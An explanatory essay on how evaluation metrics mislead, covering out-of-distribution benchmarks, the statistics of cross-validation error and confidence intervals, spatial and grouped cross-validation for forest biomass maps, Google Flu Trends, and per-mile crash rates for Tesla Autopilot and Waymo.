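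Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns, to different extents, in four of five other datasets. In one of these, Waterbirds, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy peaked at different stages of training. They attribute the trade-off to spurious correlations, such as between bird and background, and prove that it can happen even in a simple linear model. Adding a spurious feature to this model reduces the in-distribution error but increases the out-of-distribution error if the feature's behaviour changes enough between settings.

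They don't claim to know how common such cases are. The trade-off can sometimes be avoided, since methods that use extra knowledge about the task have beaten their best models on Camelyon17 in both settings.

### Are the benchmarks testing the right thing?

Many training methods are meant to resist spurious correlations. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared several of them on seven datasets and found that ordinary training on average loss, carefully implemented, did as well as the best. The special methods may not work, or they may have little room to help on these datasets because relying on spurious correlations does little harm to a model's average performance on the new data.

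Salaudeen and other co-authors made the second argument in another 2025 paper, *Are domain generalization benchmarks with accuracy on the line misspecified?* If higher in-distribution accuracy always brings higher out-of-distribution accuracy ("accuracy on the line"), a benchmark can't distinguish a model that avoids spurious correlations from one that is simply better on average. They therefore recommend prioritizing datasets without this pattern. OODSelect's subsets provide such tests from existing data.

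Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with artificial colours, is a more demanding test. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a version in which colour is related to the label in the same direction in two parts of the data and in the opposite direction in the third. Standard methods did well on the first two parts and poorly on the third. Adding data with a weaker relation in the usual direction left a large gap between the worst and typical results, but adding data with the reversed relation nearly closed it.

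A test like this is good for comparing methods, but it is weak evidence of how often a correlation reverses in practice, because its designers built the reversal in. The same caution applies to a benchmark made from OODSelect's subsets. A method that does well on it might still be worse for a hospital whose patients resemble the full dataset.

Later work gives developers some reason to keep using in-distribution accuracy when they have little else. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tested models on new combinations of familiar properties. Choosing which version of a model to keep by in-distribution accuracy usually worked better than choosing by accuracy on a single combination held out from training. But the versions chosen by in-distribution accuracy still fell short of the best available accuracy by 9.26% on average. *One Model, Many Behaviors*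 (2026) found that models' ability to recognise that an image is unlike the training data improved with in-distribution accuracy only up to about 76%, the level of a standard network, and then declined.

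## Cross-validation on independent data: which error it estimates

Developers with few cases often estimate in-distribution accuracy by cross-validation. Even when all the cases are independent and come from the population that the model will serve, the result mainly describes how well the training method does on average, which can differ from how well the specific model being released will do. The usual margin of error around the estimate can also be much too small.

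Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2023), in *Cross-Validation*, give a simulation in which the margin of error fails badly. They generated 90 cases with 1,000 features each, only four of which affected the outcome, and fitted a form of logistic regression that gives most features no weight. Even the best possible model would have misclassified 20% of new cases. They then used ten-fold cross-validation to estimate the error and calculate a 90% confidence interval. The interval should miss the true error in 10% of repetitions, but it missed in 31%.

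The intervals would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss only 10% of the time. For example, if the estimated error is 42%, the usual interval runs from about 33% to 51%, and the wider one runs from 28% to 56%.

### The fitted model's error and the average error

"The true error" can mean two things, and people call both of them the generalisation error. For a model f̂ fitted to training inputs X and outcomes Y, the error of that particular model is

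Err_XY = E[ℓ(f̂(x_new), y_new) | X, Y]

where (x_new, y_new) is a new case from the same population and ℓ is the loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, Err_XY is the share of all future cases that this model would get wrong. It depends on the training data, because a different sample would have produced a different model. The average over all training sets of the same size is

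Err = E[Err_XY]

Suppose that three hospitals each draw 90 patients at random from the same population and fit a model by the same method.

| | Cross-validation estimate | True error of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 36% | 43% |
| Hospital 2 | 42% | 38% |
| Hospital 3 | 45% | 42% |
| Average | 41% | 41% |

If these hospitals are typical, Err is about 41%, and the estimates are right on average. But the hospital with the lowest estimate has the worst model. These estimates would serve a researcher comparing training methods well, because the researcher needs Err. Hospital 1, however, is about to use its own model on patients, so it needs Err_XY, which its estimate of 36% understates by seven points.

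### Why the estimate does not follow the fitted model

Statisticians had noticed before that cross-validation estimates follow Err_XY only weakly. Bates and colleagues proved that in one standard setting they do not follow it at all. The setting is a linear model,

y_i = x_iᵀθ + ε_i

where x_i holds the features of case i, θ holds the true coefficients, and ε_i is normally distributed noise with the same variance σ² for every case. The developer uses ordinary least squares, which chooses the coefficients θ̂ that minimise the sum of squared errors on the training data. The theorem states that, for given training inputs X, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of Err_XY.

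The fitted model's error on new cases depends only on how far θ̂ is from θ, so Err_XY depends on the training outcomes only through θ̂.

The cross-validation estimate depends on the training outcomes only through the residuals, the differences y_i − x_iᵀθ̂ between the outcomes and the fitted values. Adding x_iᵀκ to every outcome, for any fixed vector κ, adds κ to the least-squares coefficients in every fold. Each held-out case's prediction and outcome then change by the same amount, so the held-out errors stay the same. Choosing κ = −θ̂ turns the outcomes into the residuals, so cross-validation gives the same estimate on the residuals as on the original outcomes.

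Finally, in linear models with normal noise, θ̂ and the residuals are known to be independent given the inputs. Err_XY depends only on θ̂ and the estimate depends only on the residuals, so they are independent too.

A developer whose training outcomes happen to produce unusually good coefficients therefore does not tend to get a lower cross-validation estimate. If another developer drew fresh outcomes for the same training inputs and ran cross-validation on them, the result would estimate the first developer's Err_XY just as well.

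The loss of precision can be calculated. Let Err_X be the average of Err_XY over fresh outcomes for the same training inputs, and let CV be the cross-validation estimate. Then

E[(CV − Err_XY)²] = E[(CV − Err_X)²] + E[Var(Err_XY | X)]

The variance term cannot be negative, so CV estimates Err_X at least as accurately as it estimates Err_XY. Bates and colleagues also show that Err_X is very close to Err when the numbers of cases and features are both large.

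One of their simulations has 100 cases, 20 features and a noise variance of 1. For this setting, the formulas in *Cross-validation* (2021), the preprint of their paper, give an average error of 1 + 20/79 = 1.25. The errors of individual fitted models vary around this average with a standard deviation of about 0.09, almost entirely because of chance in the training outcomes. The cross-validation estimate is typically off by a little more than 0.2, so its mean squared error is roughly 0.05, of which only about 0.008 comes from the difference between Err_XY and the average.

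Someone deploying a single model can still use the estimate to forecast its error, but the forecast needs a somewhat wider margin. The estimate doesn't show whether the training sample happened to produce a better model than usual. If the number of features stays fixed as the number of cases grows, the gap between Err and Err_XY shrinks faster than the noise in the estimate, so the distinction matters mostly when data are scarce.

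### How far the result extends

The theorem doesn't cover penalised methods, decision trees or neural networks. In simulations with logistic regression, the correlation between the estimate and Err_XY was small but larger than for least squares, and the estimate was still slightly closer to Err. The preprint also tests ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. The correlation stayed small with a weak penalty but rose to as much as 0.15 with stronger ones. The researchers suspect this is because a model that overfits less leaves the held-out cases more like fresh data. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in Err_XY between fitted models.

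Other common methods have the same limitation for least squares, including the bootstrap, which resamples the data with replacement. A developer who needs the error of one particular model can avoid the problem by testing it on held-out data and releasing that same model. The resulting estimate is less precise, however. When Bates and colleagues kept 20% of the cases for testing, the intervals were a little over twice as wide as those from cross-validation, and the model had fewer cases to learn from.

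Many developers retrain on all the data after such a test, because the extra cases usually improve the model. The test result then applies to the earlier model, not the one they will use. Bates and colleagues advise against retraining if the developer wants a valid interval, although they judge the resulting error too small to be a major concern in practice.

Ten-fold cross-validation also slightly overestimates the error of a model trained on all the data, since each of its models trains on only 90% of them. In a simulation with 100 cases and 20 features, the average estimate was 30.4%, while the average error of models trained on all the cases was 28.7%. Using more folds reduces this difference.

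### Why the intervals are too narrow

The main reason 31% of the intervals missed is the standard error, not the difference between Err and Err_XY, since the intervals missed both quantities about equally often. The usual calculation divides the standard deviation of the n individual errors by √n, which is correct only if the errors are independent. They are dependent even when the cases are drawn independently, because every case both trains some models and tests another.

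The same model predicts every case in a fold, so if that model is poor, its predictions for all of those cases are more likely to be wrong. Different folds have different models, but with ten folds, any two models share eight-ninths of their training cases. An unusual case in one fold also helps train the models that predict the other nine folds.

Let a₁ be the variance of a single error, a₂ the covariance of two errors in the same fold and a₃ the covariance of two errors in different folds. With n cases in K folds, the variance of the cross-validation estimate is

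Var(CV) = [a₁ + (n/K − 1)a₂ + (n − n/K)a₃] / n

The usual calculation keeps only a₁/n. With 90 cases and ten folds, it leaves 8a₂ + 81a₃ out of the numerator. Each covariance may be tiny, but each case has 89 of them. In the simulation with 1,000 features, the true variance was about 2.65 times the usual estimate. If a₂ and a₃ were equal, a correlation of 0.019 between errors would produce that factor.

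This also explains the 31% figure. The usual 90% interval extends 1.645 estimated standard errors on either side, but the true standard error is √2.65 = 1.63 times the estimated one. The interval therefore extends only about one true standard error on either side, and a normally distributed estimate falls farther than that from its mean 31% of the time.

Estimating a₂ and a₃ from the same run can't give an unbiased estimate of the cross-validation estimate's variance in every population. Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no estimator based on a single run can. Correlation moves the errors up or down together, but the spread of the 90 errors around their average doesn't change when all of them shift by the same amount, and one run provides only one such shift. The proof doesn't rule out estimates that are slightly biased, rely on extra assumptions or use more than one run.

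### Nested cross-validation

Bates and colleagues chose to use more runs. Their method, nested cross-validation, repeatedly checks a cross-validation estimate against cases that played no part in it:

1. Divide the data into ten folds and set one aside.
2. Run cross-validation on the other nine to get an estimate.
3. Fit a model to all nine and measure its average error on the fold set aside.
4. Square the difference between the estimate and that average error.
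5. Subtract the part of the squared difference that comes from testing on so few cases, which is the variance of the individual errors in the fold divided by their number.

The developer does this for each fold, repeats the procedure with about 200 random divisions of the data, and averages the results. The average is an unbiased estimate of the mean squared error of cross-validation on a slightly smaller dataset. Its square root, after a small correction for size, replaces the usual standard error. The subtraction in step 5 works because the cases in the outer fold are independent of everything else, so their variance is easy to estimate.

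The table gives the preprint's results for intervals that should miss the fitted model's error 10% of the time. The first row uses almost the same setting as the simulation at the start of this section. For the crime and crop data, the researchers drew small samples from larger real datasets and measured the true error on the remaining cases.

| Data | Usual intervals: missed | Nested intervals: missed | Width of nested intervals relative to usual ones |
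|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90 cases, 1,000 features | 28% | 13% | 1.53 |
| Simulated, 200 cases, 1,000 features | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |
| Simulated, 100 cases, 20 features | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| Crime rates, 50 US communities | 24% | 14% | 2.82 |
| Crime rates, 100 US communities | 17% | 9% | 1.46 |
| Crop type, 50 cases | 14% | 8% | 1.21 |

Nested cross-validation was closer to the target in every row, but with 50 communities its intervals still missed 14% of the time, despite being almost three times as wide. It also needs about 1,000 times as many model fits. These take around ten seconds on a personal computer for logistic regression on 90 cases, but are infeasible for a large neural network.

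The correction isn't always necessary. The usual intervals should be more reliable with more cases per feature and stronger penalties on large coefficients. In a plain linear model with 20 features, though, they were not reliable until there were about 400 cases.

### Coverage on 2,047 datasets

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured how often such intervals fail on 2,047 public binary classification datasets of the kind developers use for benchmarking. The datasets had a median of 1,901 cases and 18 features. Intervals from five-fold cross-validation that should have contained the true AUC 95% of the time did so only about 55% of the time.

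Roth's intervals use the standard deviation of the five fold scores, divided by √5, whereas those in Bates and colleagues' simulations use the standard deviation of the individual errors. A standard deviation calculated from five scores is very uncertain, so even if the scores were independent and normally distributed, an interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side would contain the true value only about 88% of the time. Correlation between folds is the natural explanation for much of the remaining gap. But nobody knows the true AUC on a real dataset, so measured coverage also depends on the estimate used in its place, and noise in that estimate would make more intervals appear to miss.

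Roth's correction omits the division by √5, which makes the intervals 2.2 times as wide. This raised coverage to about 87%, still short of 95%. If the folds were independent, intervals that wide would cover the true value about 99% of the time. The correction is easy to apply, but no theory guarantees its coverage on a new dataset.

A score that the developer selected for being high tends to be too high, and changing the width of its confidence interval does not correct this. When Roth trained the same kind of model with ten random seeds and reported the best result, the AUC was too high by 0.045 on average. Choosing between model configurations by their test scores added 0.040. The inflation from choosing a seed disappeared by about 5,000 cases, as chance differences between seeds became smaller. Developers can avoid this inflation by making every choice inside the training folds, so that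 the held-out fold tests the whole procedure, including those choices.

### Precise about the method, less so about the model

Even so, a single held-out test is no better than cross-validation for estimating average performance. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) argue in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* that researchers should use cross-validation more. Fewer than 14% of the 10,963 healthcare studies covered by earlier reviews reported using it. Many popular public datasets have fewer than 1,000 cases.

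Eve and colleagues split the data at random many times, train and test a model on each split, and average the scores. With K splits, the variance of that average is

σ²/K + (K − 1)τ/K

where σ² is the variance of the score from one split and τ is the covariance between the scores from two splits. More splits reduce the variance towards τ but never below it. An older approximation sets τ to σ² times the share of cases used for testing. With a 20% test share, the variance falls to 36% of its single-split value after five splits and 24% after 20, and it can't go below 20%. Continuing past the first few splits would then seem hardly worthwhile.

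The experiments gave a more favourable result, measured by how much larger a single test set would have to be to match the precision of repeated splitting. In simulations, 200 splits were as precise as a test set about five times as large for ridge regression and 15 times as large for another method. On real data, including tissue images and text, 20 splits were as precise as a test set up to about 11 times as large.

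If each test set contains 20% of the data, one 11 times as large would be more than twice the size of the whole dataset. The method can match the precision of such a test set because it averages over models as well as cases. A case that half of the models get wrong contributes 0.5 to the average, instead of 0 or 1, so the cases' contributions vary less. The gain therefore applies to the average performance of a training method, and doesn't give a developer the same precision about one fitted model.

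*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) derives an exact formula for the variance of a cross-validation estimate, separating the part due to which cases were sampled from the part due to how they were split. For a given training share, the sampling part is the same for every scheme. Splitting adds variance when some cases are used more often than others for testing or training. In five-fold cross-validation, every case is tested exactly once. With five random splits that each test 20% of the data, about a third of the cases are never tested, while others are tested several times. Five folds are therefore normally the most efficient choice for a developer who can fit only five models.

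Under further assumptions, O'Connell and Speiser find that the variance is lowest with leave-one-out cross-validation, which uses as many folds as there are cases. They are again estimating the expected performance of models trained on random samples.

Leave-one-out cross-validation (k = n) can estimate a fitted model's own error poorly. In *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*, Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025) prove that, for any learning rule that minimises error on its training cases, there is some population in which the mean squared error of k-fold cross-validation is at least a constant times √k/n. An independent test set of n cases would have a mean squared error proportional to 1/n.

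Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger's later paper, *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* (2026), concentrates on a rule that ignores the features and always predicts the more common label in the training data. If the labels of 100 cases come from fair coin tosses, every model has a true error of 50%. When the sample contains exactly 50 heads and 50 tails, leaving out a head makes tails the majority, so the rule wrongly predicts tails for the omitted case. The reverse happens when a tail is left out, so leave-one-out cross-validation estimates the error at 100%. Ties occur in about 8% of samples, which is enough to make the mean squared error of the leave-one-out estimate about nine times as large as that of an estimate from a separate test set of 100 cases.

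This is a worst case, and the bound matters less in ordinary use. With ten folds, √k is about 3.2 however large the dataset is, so the bound still allows the error to shrink in proportion to 1/n. The 2026 paper rules out that rate only when the number of folds grows with the number of cases.

The coin-toss example is also consistent with O'Connell and Speiser's result about leave-one-out, which assumes that the joint effects of several cases contribute little to the variance. In the coin-toss example, joint effects account for all of the variance, because no single label has any effect until the others are known. Nachum and colleagues show that no number of folds is best for every problem.

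### An average over the collected cases

Even a perfect interval for Err or Err_XY would describe only the population that the data came from. Like any other test-set average, the cross-validation estimate is a weighted sum over subgroups, so it can hide a high error in a small subgroup. If the developer of the camera system from the first section had cross-validated on the 10,000 images and found the same errors, the estimate would be 1.78%, with a 90% interval from about 1.6% to 2.0%. Making that interval 1.6 times as wide would extend it to about 1.4% and 2.1%, still far below the 40% error in low sun.

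Cross-validation can help measure that 40% if someone has labelled the low-sun images. A single test fold of 1,000 images would contain about 20 of them, which gives the low-sun error estimate a standard error of 11 percentage points. Cross-validation tests all 200 low-sun images, which reduces the standard error to about 3.5 points if we ignore the correlation between errors.

Cross-validation can't estimate the error under conditions outside the data. At the two hospitals where Zech and colleagues trained their X-ray networks, it would not have revealed how much worse the networks did in Indiana, and more folds or repeats would only have made the high score look more certain. Even within one source, conditions can change over time. Roth found that random folds, which mix earlier and later cases, inflated the AUC by an average of 0.023 on 14 datasets with genuine timestamps.

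A condition that never occurs in the data has no weight in the average. If none of the 10,000 road images shows snow, cross-validation gives the same estimate whether the camera system works perfectly in snow or fails every time.

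## A forest biomass map: cross-validation when cases are not independent

Cross-validation can give a badly wrong estimate of even a training method's average error when the cases are not independent. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict the above-ground biomass (the mass of living trees) of forests in central Africa. The model appeared to explain 53% of the variation in biomass when the folds were chosen at random, but it explained 14% when they were separated in space. It explained almost none at places more than 100 km from any training data.

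### The data and the two kinds of fold

Researchers use biomass maps to estimate how much carbon forests store. Two widely used maps of tropical forests showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa, although both had good validation results. Ploton and colleagues suspected that the validation was flawed and repeated the standard procedure with unusually good data.

The data came from 113 logging concessions in five countries, where foresters had measured 11.8 million trees in 191,563 plots. The researchers combined the plots within each square kilometre and removed squares with thin forest cover, too few plots or other problems, which left 28,225. They trained a random forest (a set of decision trees) on nine satellite measurements of reflected light and 27 variables describing climate, terrain and soil.

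For the usual test, they divided the squares into ten folds at random. For the spatial test, they grouped the squares into 44 clusters, with no two squares in a cluster more than 150 km apart, and left out one cluster at a time. They chose 150 km because biomass was correlated between places up to about 120 km apart.

| | R² | Typical error, tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random folds | 0.53 | 56.5 (19%) |
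| 44 spatial folds | 0.14 | 77.5 (26%) |
| Always predicting the training average | | 82 (27.7%) |

R² is the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass, and the typical error is the root mean squared error (RMSE). In the spatial test, using all 36 variables reduced the typical error by only about 5% compared with using none of them.

The result of a spatial test depends on the size of the clusters, so the researchers also varied the distance between test and training squares. They picked 1,000 test squares, removed all training squares within a given radius of each one and retrained the model. R² was 0.50 with no squares removed, about 0.15 with a radius of 50 km and almost zero beyond 100 km.

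### Why nearby plots make the test easy

Neighbouring squares tend to have similar biomass, a pattern called spatial autocorrelation. Random folds scatter the test squares among the training squares, so a model can score well by reproducing the biomass of nearby training squares.

Suppose a model does nothing except copy the biomass of the nearest training square. If the correlation between the biomass of two squares a distance d apart is ρ(d), then

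R² = ρ(d)²

A correlation of 0.73 between neighbours is enough to produce an R² of 0.53, even though the model has learned nothing about what makes forests dense. If the nearest training square is far enough away that the correlation is only 0.1, R² falls to 0.01.

The random forest seems to have done something similar. When Ploton and colleagues trained another random forest on the squares' coordinates alone, it performed about as well as the original at every distance. They could also predict a square's coordinates from its climate, terrain, soil and reflected light, with a typical error of about 25 km. The original model never received the coordinates, but a square's approximate location could be inferred from its inputs well enough for the model to use the biomass of nearby squares.

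They found the same pattern in a global map of nematode worms. The map's model used 73 variables and had a reported R² of 0.86 from random folds. A model that used only the coordinates reached 0.80.

Analysts often check a model's errors for spatial patterns, but this would not have revealed the problem. The biomass model's errors had no spatial pattern, even with random folds, because its predictions already included that pattern.

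This is a form of leakage, in which a model gets information about the test cases during training that it would not have in use. In the simplest form, the training data contains copies of test cases. Roth measured the effect of this by duplicating 10% of cases across the split. AUC rose for both decision trees, which can memorise individual cases, and naive Bayes, a much simpler method. Relative to its variation between datasets, the rise was three times as large for decision trees. Ploton and colleagues likewise found that overfitting was less obvious with linear models on the biomass data.

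Other forms of leakage may matter much less. Roth found that using the whole dataset to put variables on a common scale before splitting it changed AUC by no more than about 0.005 on average, as did similar mistakes that textbooks warn against. Most of the datasets Roth tested had no spatial or grouped structure, and Roth leaves open whether the results apply to data with such structure. Roth also cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that had catalogued 648 papers affected by leakage, in 30 fields, by mid-2024.

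Ploton and colleagues conclude that the earlier biomass maps are probably no better than simple interpolation between the measured places, and very uncertain far from them. They do not claim that the maps are wrong.

### When spatial folds are too pessimistic

Making a map may require only interpolation if the measured places are close together. Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argue in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that, in that case, spatial folds test the model on a harder task than making the map.

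They tested this on a 928 by 1,642 km region of the Amazon basin. They treated an existing biomass map as the truth so they could calculate the model's real RMSE over the whole region. They trained random forests on 500 cells at a time and repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling patterns.

When the training cells were evenly or randomly spread, random folds estimated the error almost correctly. When the cells were clustered, random folds underestimated the error, because every test cell had training cells nearby while most of the map had none nearby. Spatial folds overestimated the error for all three patterns. Removing all training cells within 350 km of each test cell, as Ploton and colleagues did in their distance test, overestimated the error severely.

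The weighted sum behind a test-set average explains both failures, if we treat distance from the training data as the property that defines the subgroups. Suppose a model's typical error is 55 tonnes per hectare close to training plots and 80 far from them, and that 40% of the map is far away. Squared errors can be averaged, so the map's RMSE is

√(0.6 × 55² + 0.4 × 80²) = 66

Random folds that test only nearby places would give 55, and spatial folds that test only distant ones would give 80. Both figures can be accurate for the places tested, but neither test matches the map's mix of distances.

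Wadoux and colleagues therefore recommend testing on a probability sample, in which every place on the map has a known, non-zero chance of selection. With simple random sampling, the average squared error at the selected places is an unbiased estimate of the average over the whole map. Test places that lie next to training places do not bias the estimate, because random sampling selects them, on average, in proportion to their share of the map. Autocorrelation between neighbouring forests does not bias it either, because the evaluator selects the test places independently of one another.

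This is the right basis for judging a map's average accuracy, but it doesn't show how well the model would do in another forest. The objection also doesn't justify the figure of 0.53 for central Africa, because the plots there lay in dense clusters with large unsampled areas between them, and Wadoux and colleagues found random folds too optimistic for that pattern. The model's accuracy over the whole map was probably between the random-fold and spatial-fold results.

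Probability samples are often unavailable. *Europe-wide maps of biomass density based on satellite remote sensing data* explains that countries' forest inventories follow different protocols and that access to the data is mostly restricted. Researchers still use spatial folds. *Managed rainforests support higher carbon density and sequestration in the Congo Basin* had about 825,000 training pixels and tested most of its biomass models on ten spatial folds.

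### Matching the folds to the map

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, argue that folds should reproduce the situation in which the model will make predictions. Their approach starts by comparing two sets of distances. Let F(d) be the share of map cells with a training plot within distance d, and let G(d) be the share of training plots with another training plot within d. The difference can be summarised by the Wasserstein distance,

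W = ∫ |F(d) − G(d)| dd

If every plot is 2 km from its nearest neighbour but every map cell is 30 km from the nearest plot, W is 28 km, and random folds will make the task look much easier than it is. If the plots are a random sample of the map, W is close to zero and random folds are suitable.

Linnenbrink and Meyer helped develop k-fold nearest neighbour distance matching, which chooses folds so that the distances from test plots to training plots resemble those from map cells to training plots. Brenning and Suesse proposed another method in 2026, which weights the test results so that they approximate the conditions of the map.

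Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon simulation with four sampling patterns. Distance matching gave reliable estimates when the training plots were randomly spread, clustered or missing from some areas. But when the model had to predict for a separate region, distance matching and spatial folds both underestimated the error. The researchers could make the distances between folds more like those the model would face, but no choice of folds could include conditions missing from the training data.

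They recommend limiting the accuracy claim to the "area of applicability", the part of the map where the predictor values differ from the training data no more than they did in cross-validation. The estimates were closer to the true error within that area. Random folds give a much smaller area, so their better accuracy figure applies to less of the map.

### Pupils, patients and drives

The same choice arises whenever cases come in groups. In *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation*, a report for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, Keevers (2019) uses the example of predicting pupils' marks, which depend partly on the pupil and partly on the school. Leaving out individual pupils estimates how well the model will do for other pupils at the same schools, while leaving out whole schools estimates how well it will do at new ones.

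Suppose that schools' average marks vary with a standard deviation of 10, and that pupils' marks vary around their school's average by the same amount. A model that has seen 25 pupils from a school can predict the average mark of those pupils for the next one. Its typical error is

√(10² + 10²/25) = 10.2

At a new school, the model can only predict the average across schools, with a typical error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1. Random folds will give an error close to 10.2, because nearly every test pupil has schoolmates in the training data. That figure is right for schools already in the data, but it understates the error at other schools to which a company might sell the model.

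Medical images are grouped in a similar way, with several images per patient and many patients per hospital. If a developer splits the images at random, the test set may include patients whose other images are in the training set.

| Intended use | What each fold should leave out |
|---|---|
| New images of known patients | Images |
| New patients at the same hospitals | Patients |
| Patients at new hospitals | Hospitals |
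| New drives in the same cities | Drives |
| Driving in new cities | Cities |
| Predicting the future | Later periods |

A hospital that trains a model for its own future patients should hold out patients in cross-validation. Holding out whole hospitals could underestimate how well the model will perform there, just as spatial folds underestimated the accuracy of a well-sampled map.

Dependence between cases is extreme in video. Suppose that the 10,000 images used to test the camera system were 100 successive frames from each of 100 drives. With ten random folds, about 99% of the frames would have an adjacent frame in the training data. The 1.78% error would then be weak evidence of how the system performs on new drives.

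Grouping also reduces how much the test cases can reveal about a rare condition. If the n test cases come in groups of m, and errors within a group have correlation r, they are worth about as much as

n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

independent cases. Suppose the 200 low-sun images came from four drives, with 50 images each and a correlation of 0.5. They would be worth about eight independent images. The standard error of the 40% error rate would be about 17 percentage points, instead of the 3.5 points that independent images would give.

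### Google Flu Trends

For data collected over time, random folds let a model train on data from both before and after each test case. Keevers describes the usual alternative, in which the developer trains on earlier data and tests on a later block, sometimes with a gap between them. The developer can then move the dividing date forward and repeat the test, but the method still assumes that the future will resemble the past.

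Google Flu Trends used internet searches to estimate the share of visits to US doctors that were for flu-like illness. Its developers examined the 50 million most common searches and selected the 45 that best matched official figures from 2003 to 2007. They then tested the model on the 2007–08 season. According to *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States*, the correlation with official figures averaged 0.97 across nine regions.

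The developers had therefore used a time-ordered test, and the model had passed it. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared the model's estimates with official figures over a longer period. It also examined the version Google introduced in autumn 2009.

| | R² in the fitting period | R² in later use |
|---|---|---|
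| Original model, United States | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Original model, New York | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Updated model, United States | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Updated model, New York | 0.51 | 0.77 |

In spring 2009, the original model missed the first wave of the swine flu pandemic. It estimated only 3% of the excess illness (the amount above the seasonal baseline) in the official national figures. In the 2012–13 season, the updated model estimated 2.7 times the official excess, and its peak came three weeks late.

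R² did not reflect either error. It was 0.91 for the United States within the first pandemic wave and 0.90 within the 2012–13 season. A squared correlation shows whether two series rise and fall together, but it does not change if one of them is several times too large or too small. A developer who needs to estimate the size of an epidemic has to measure the error in that estimate, whatever folds the test uses.

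Olson and colleagues suggest that people's search behaviour had changed, and that the epidemics differed in season, location and the ages of those affected. Keevers considers the exact cause unclear. One test season also gives little evidence about other seasons, even if it contains many weekly figures from nine regions. The data from 2003 to 2008 could not have tested the model on a pandemic, however they were split, because no pandemic occurred in those years.

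The model could still have been useful with regular correction. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found in *The Parable of Google Flu* that continually recalibrating it and combining it with official figures from earlier weeks gave substantially better estimates than either source alone. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* argues that the service's poor reputation is probably undeserved and notes that the best-known criticism followed a season with unusually large errors.

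### When the relevant grouping is unknown

To choose folds that match the intended use, developers need to know which cases are related and how future cases will differ from them. Keevers warns that they may not know this in advance. A developer may split the data by patient without realising that the X-ray machine also matters, and then test the model only on images from machines that were also used for the training images.

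One way to look for such a grouping is to repeat cross-validation, leaving out whole patients, then whole machines, then whole hospitals. If accuracy drops sharply when machines are left out, the model probably depends on something specific to each machine. Ploton and colleagues tested at increasing distances in much the same way, and found that even their 150 km clusters had left some test squares too close to the training data.

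This check works only if someone recorded the property and the data include several examples of it. A developer whose images all come from one hospital can exclude patients, machines or months, but excluding the hospital would leave no training data.

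## Automated driving: crash rates per mile and stopped school buses

Companies running automated cars on public roads often summarise their safety as crashes per mile. Like test-set accuracy, this is an average, with each mile counted equally, and it can mislead in the same ways. Tesla compares the crash rate for its Autopilot system, which is used mostly on motorways, with the rate for driving on all roads. Waymo's driverless taxis injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers, but from 2025 they repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, and the crash rate did not reflect this.

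### Autopilot and motorway miles

Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed while the driver supervises. Tesla's safety reports used to give separate crash rates for driving with Autopilot engaged, with only the active safety features, and with neither. Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than other roads, so a system that drivers use mostly on motorways will have a low crash rate even if it makes no difference to safety.

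Suppose that a driver-assistance system makes crashes 10% more likely on every kind of road. The table gives crashes per million miles.

| | Motorways | Other roads | All miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| System on | 0.22 (90% of miles) | 0.66 (10% of miles) | 0.26 |
| System off | 0.20 (30% of miles) | 0.60 (70% of miles) | 0.48 |

Over all miles, the system seems to reduce crashes by 45%, which is a Simpson's reversal like the one with the kidney-stone treatments.

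An outsider who sees only the last column can correct for road type with two more pieces of information. One is m, the share of miles on motorways, for each kind of driving. The other is k, the crash rate on other roads divided by the rate on motorways. If C is the rate over all miles, the motorway rate is

r = C / [m + (1 − m)k]

With k = 3, this gives 0.22 with the system on and 0.20 with it off, as in the table. But if the outsider wrongly believes that k is 2, the rates are 0.24 and 0.28, and the system seems to make motorways 15% safer. Correcting for road type therefore requires an accurate estimate of how much more dangerous the other roads are.

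In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Noah Goodall (2023) developed a way to adjust Tesla's quarterly crash rates like this. He controlled for road type using data from a naturalistic driving study, which recorded people's everyday driving in the same car models. He also controlled for driver age, because a carmaker's customers can differ in age from the general public. He argued that a manufacturer's crash rates can't be meaningfully compared with other data unless both use the same definitions of a crash and distance driven.

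Those definitions can change even within one company's reports. Tesla switched to different safety metrics in its report for April to June 2021 and later revised its published crash rates. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) discusses the revision.

Adjusting for road type and age still leaves differences within each group. Drivers may switch the system on in light traffic and good weather, and take over when the road gets difficult. If they then crash, the crash counts against the system only if the system was active within a set time before it, so the measured crash rate also depends on that time limit.

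### How Waymo's crash rate compares with human drivers'

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Its comparisons with human drivers are much more careful than one based on a single crash rate for all roads. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an early study of 7.1 million miles that corrected for vehicle type, road type and unreported crashes. The study found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. A later study covered 56.7 million miles and separated the crashes into eleven types. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

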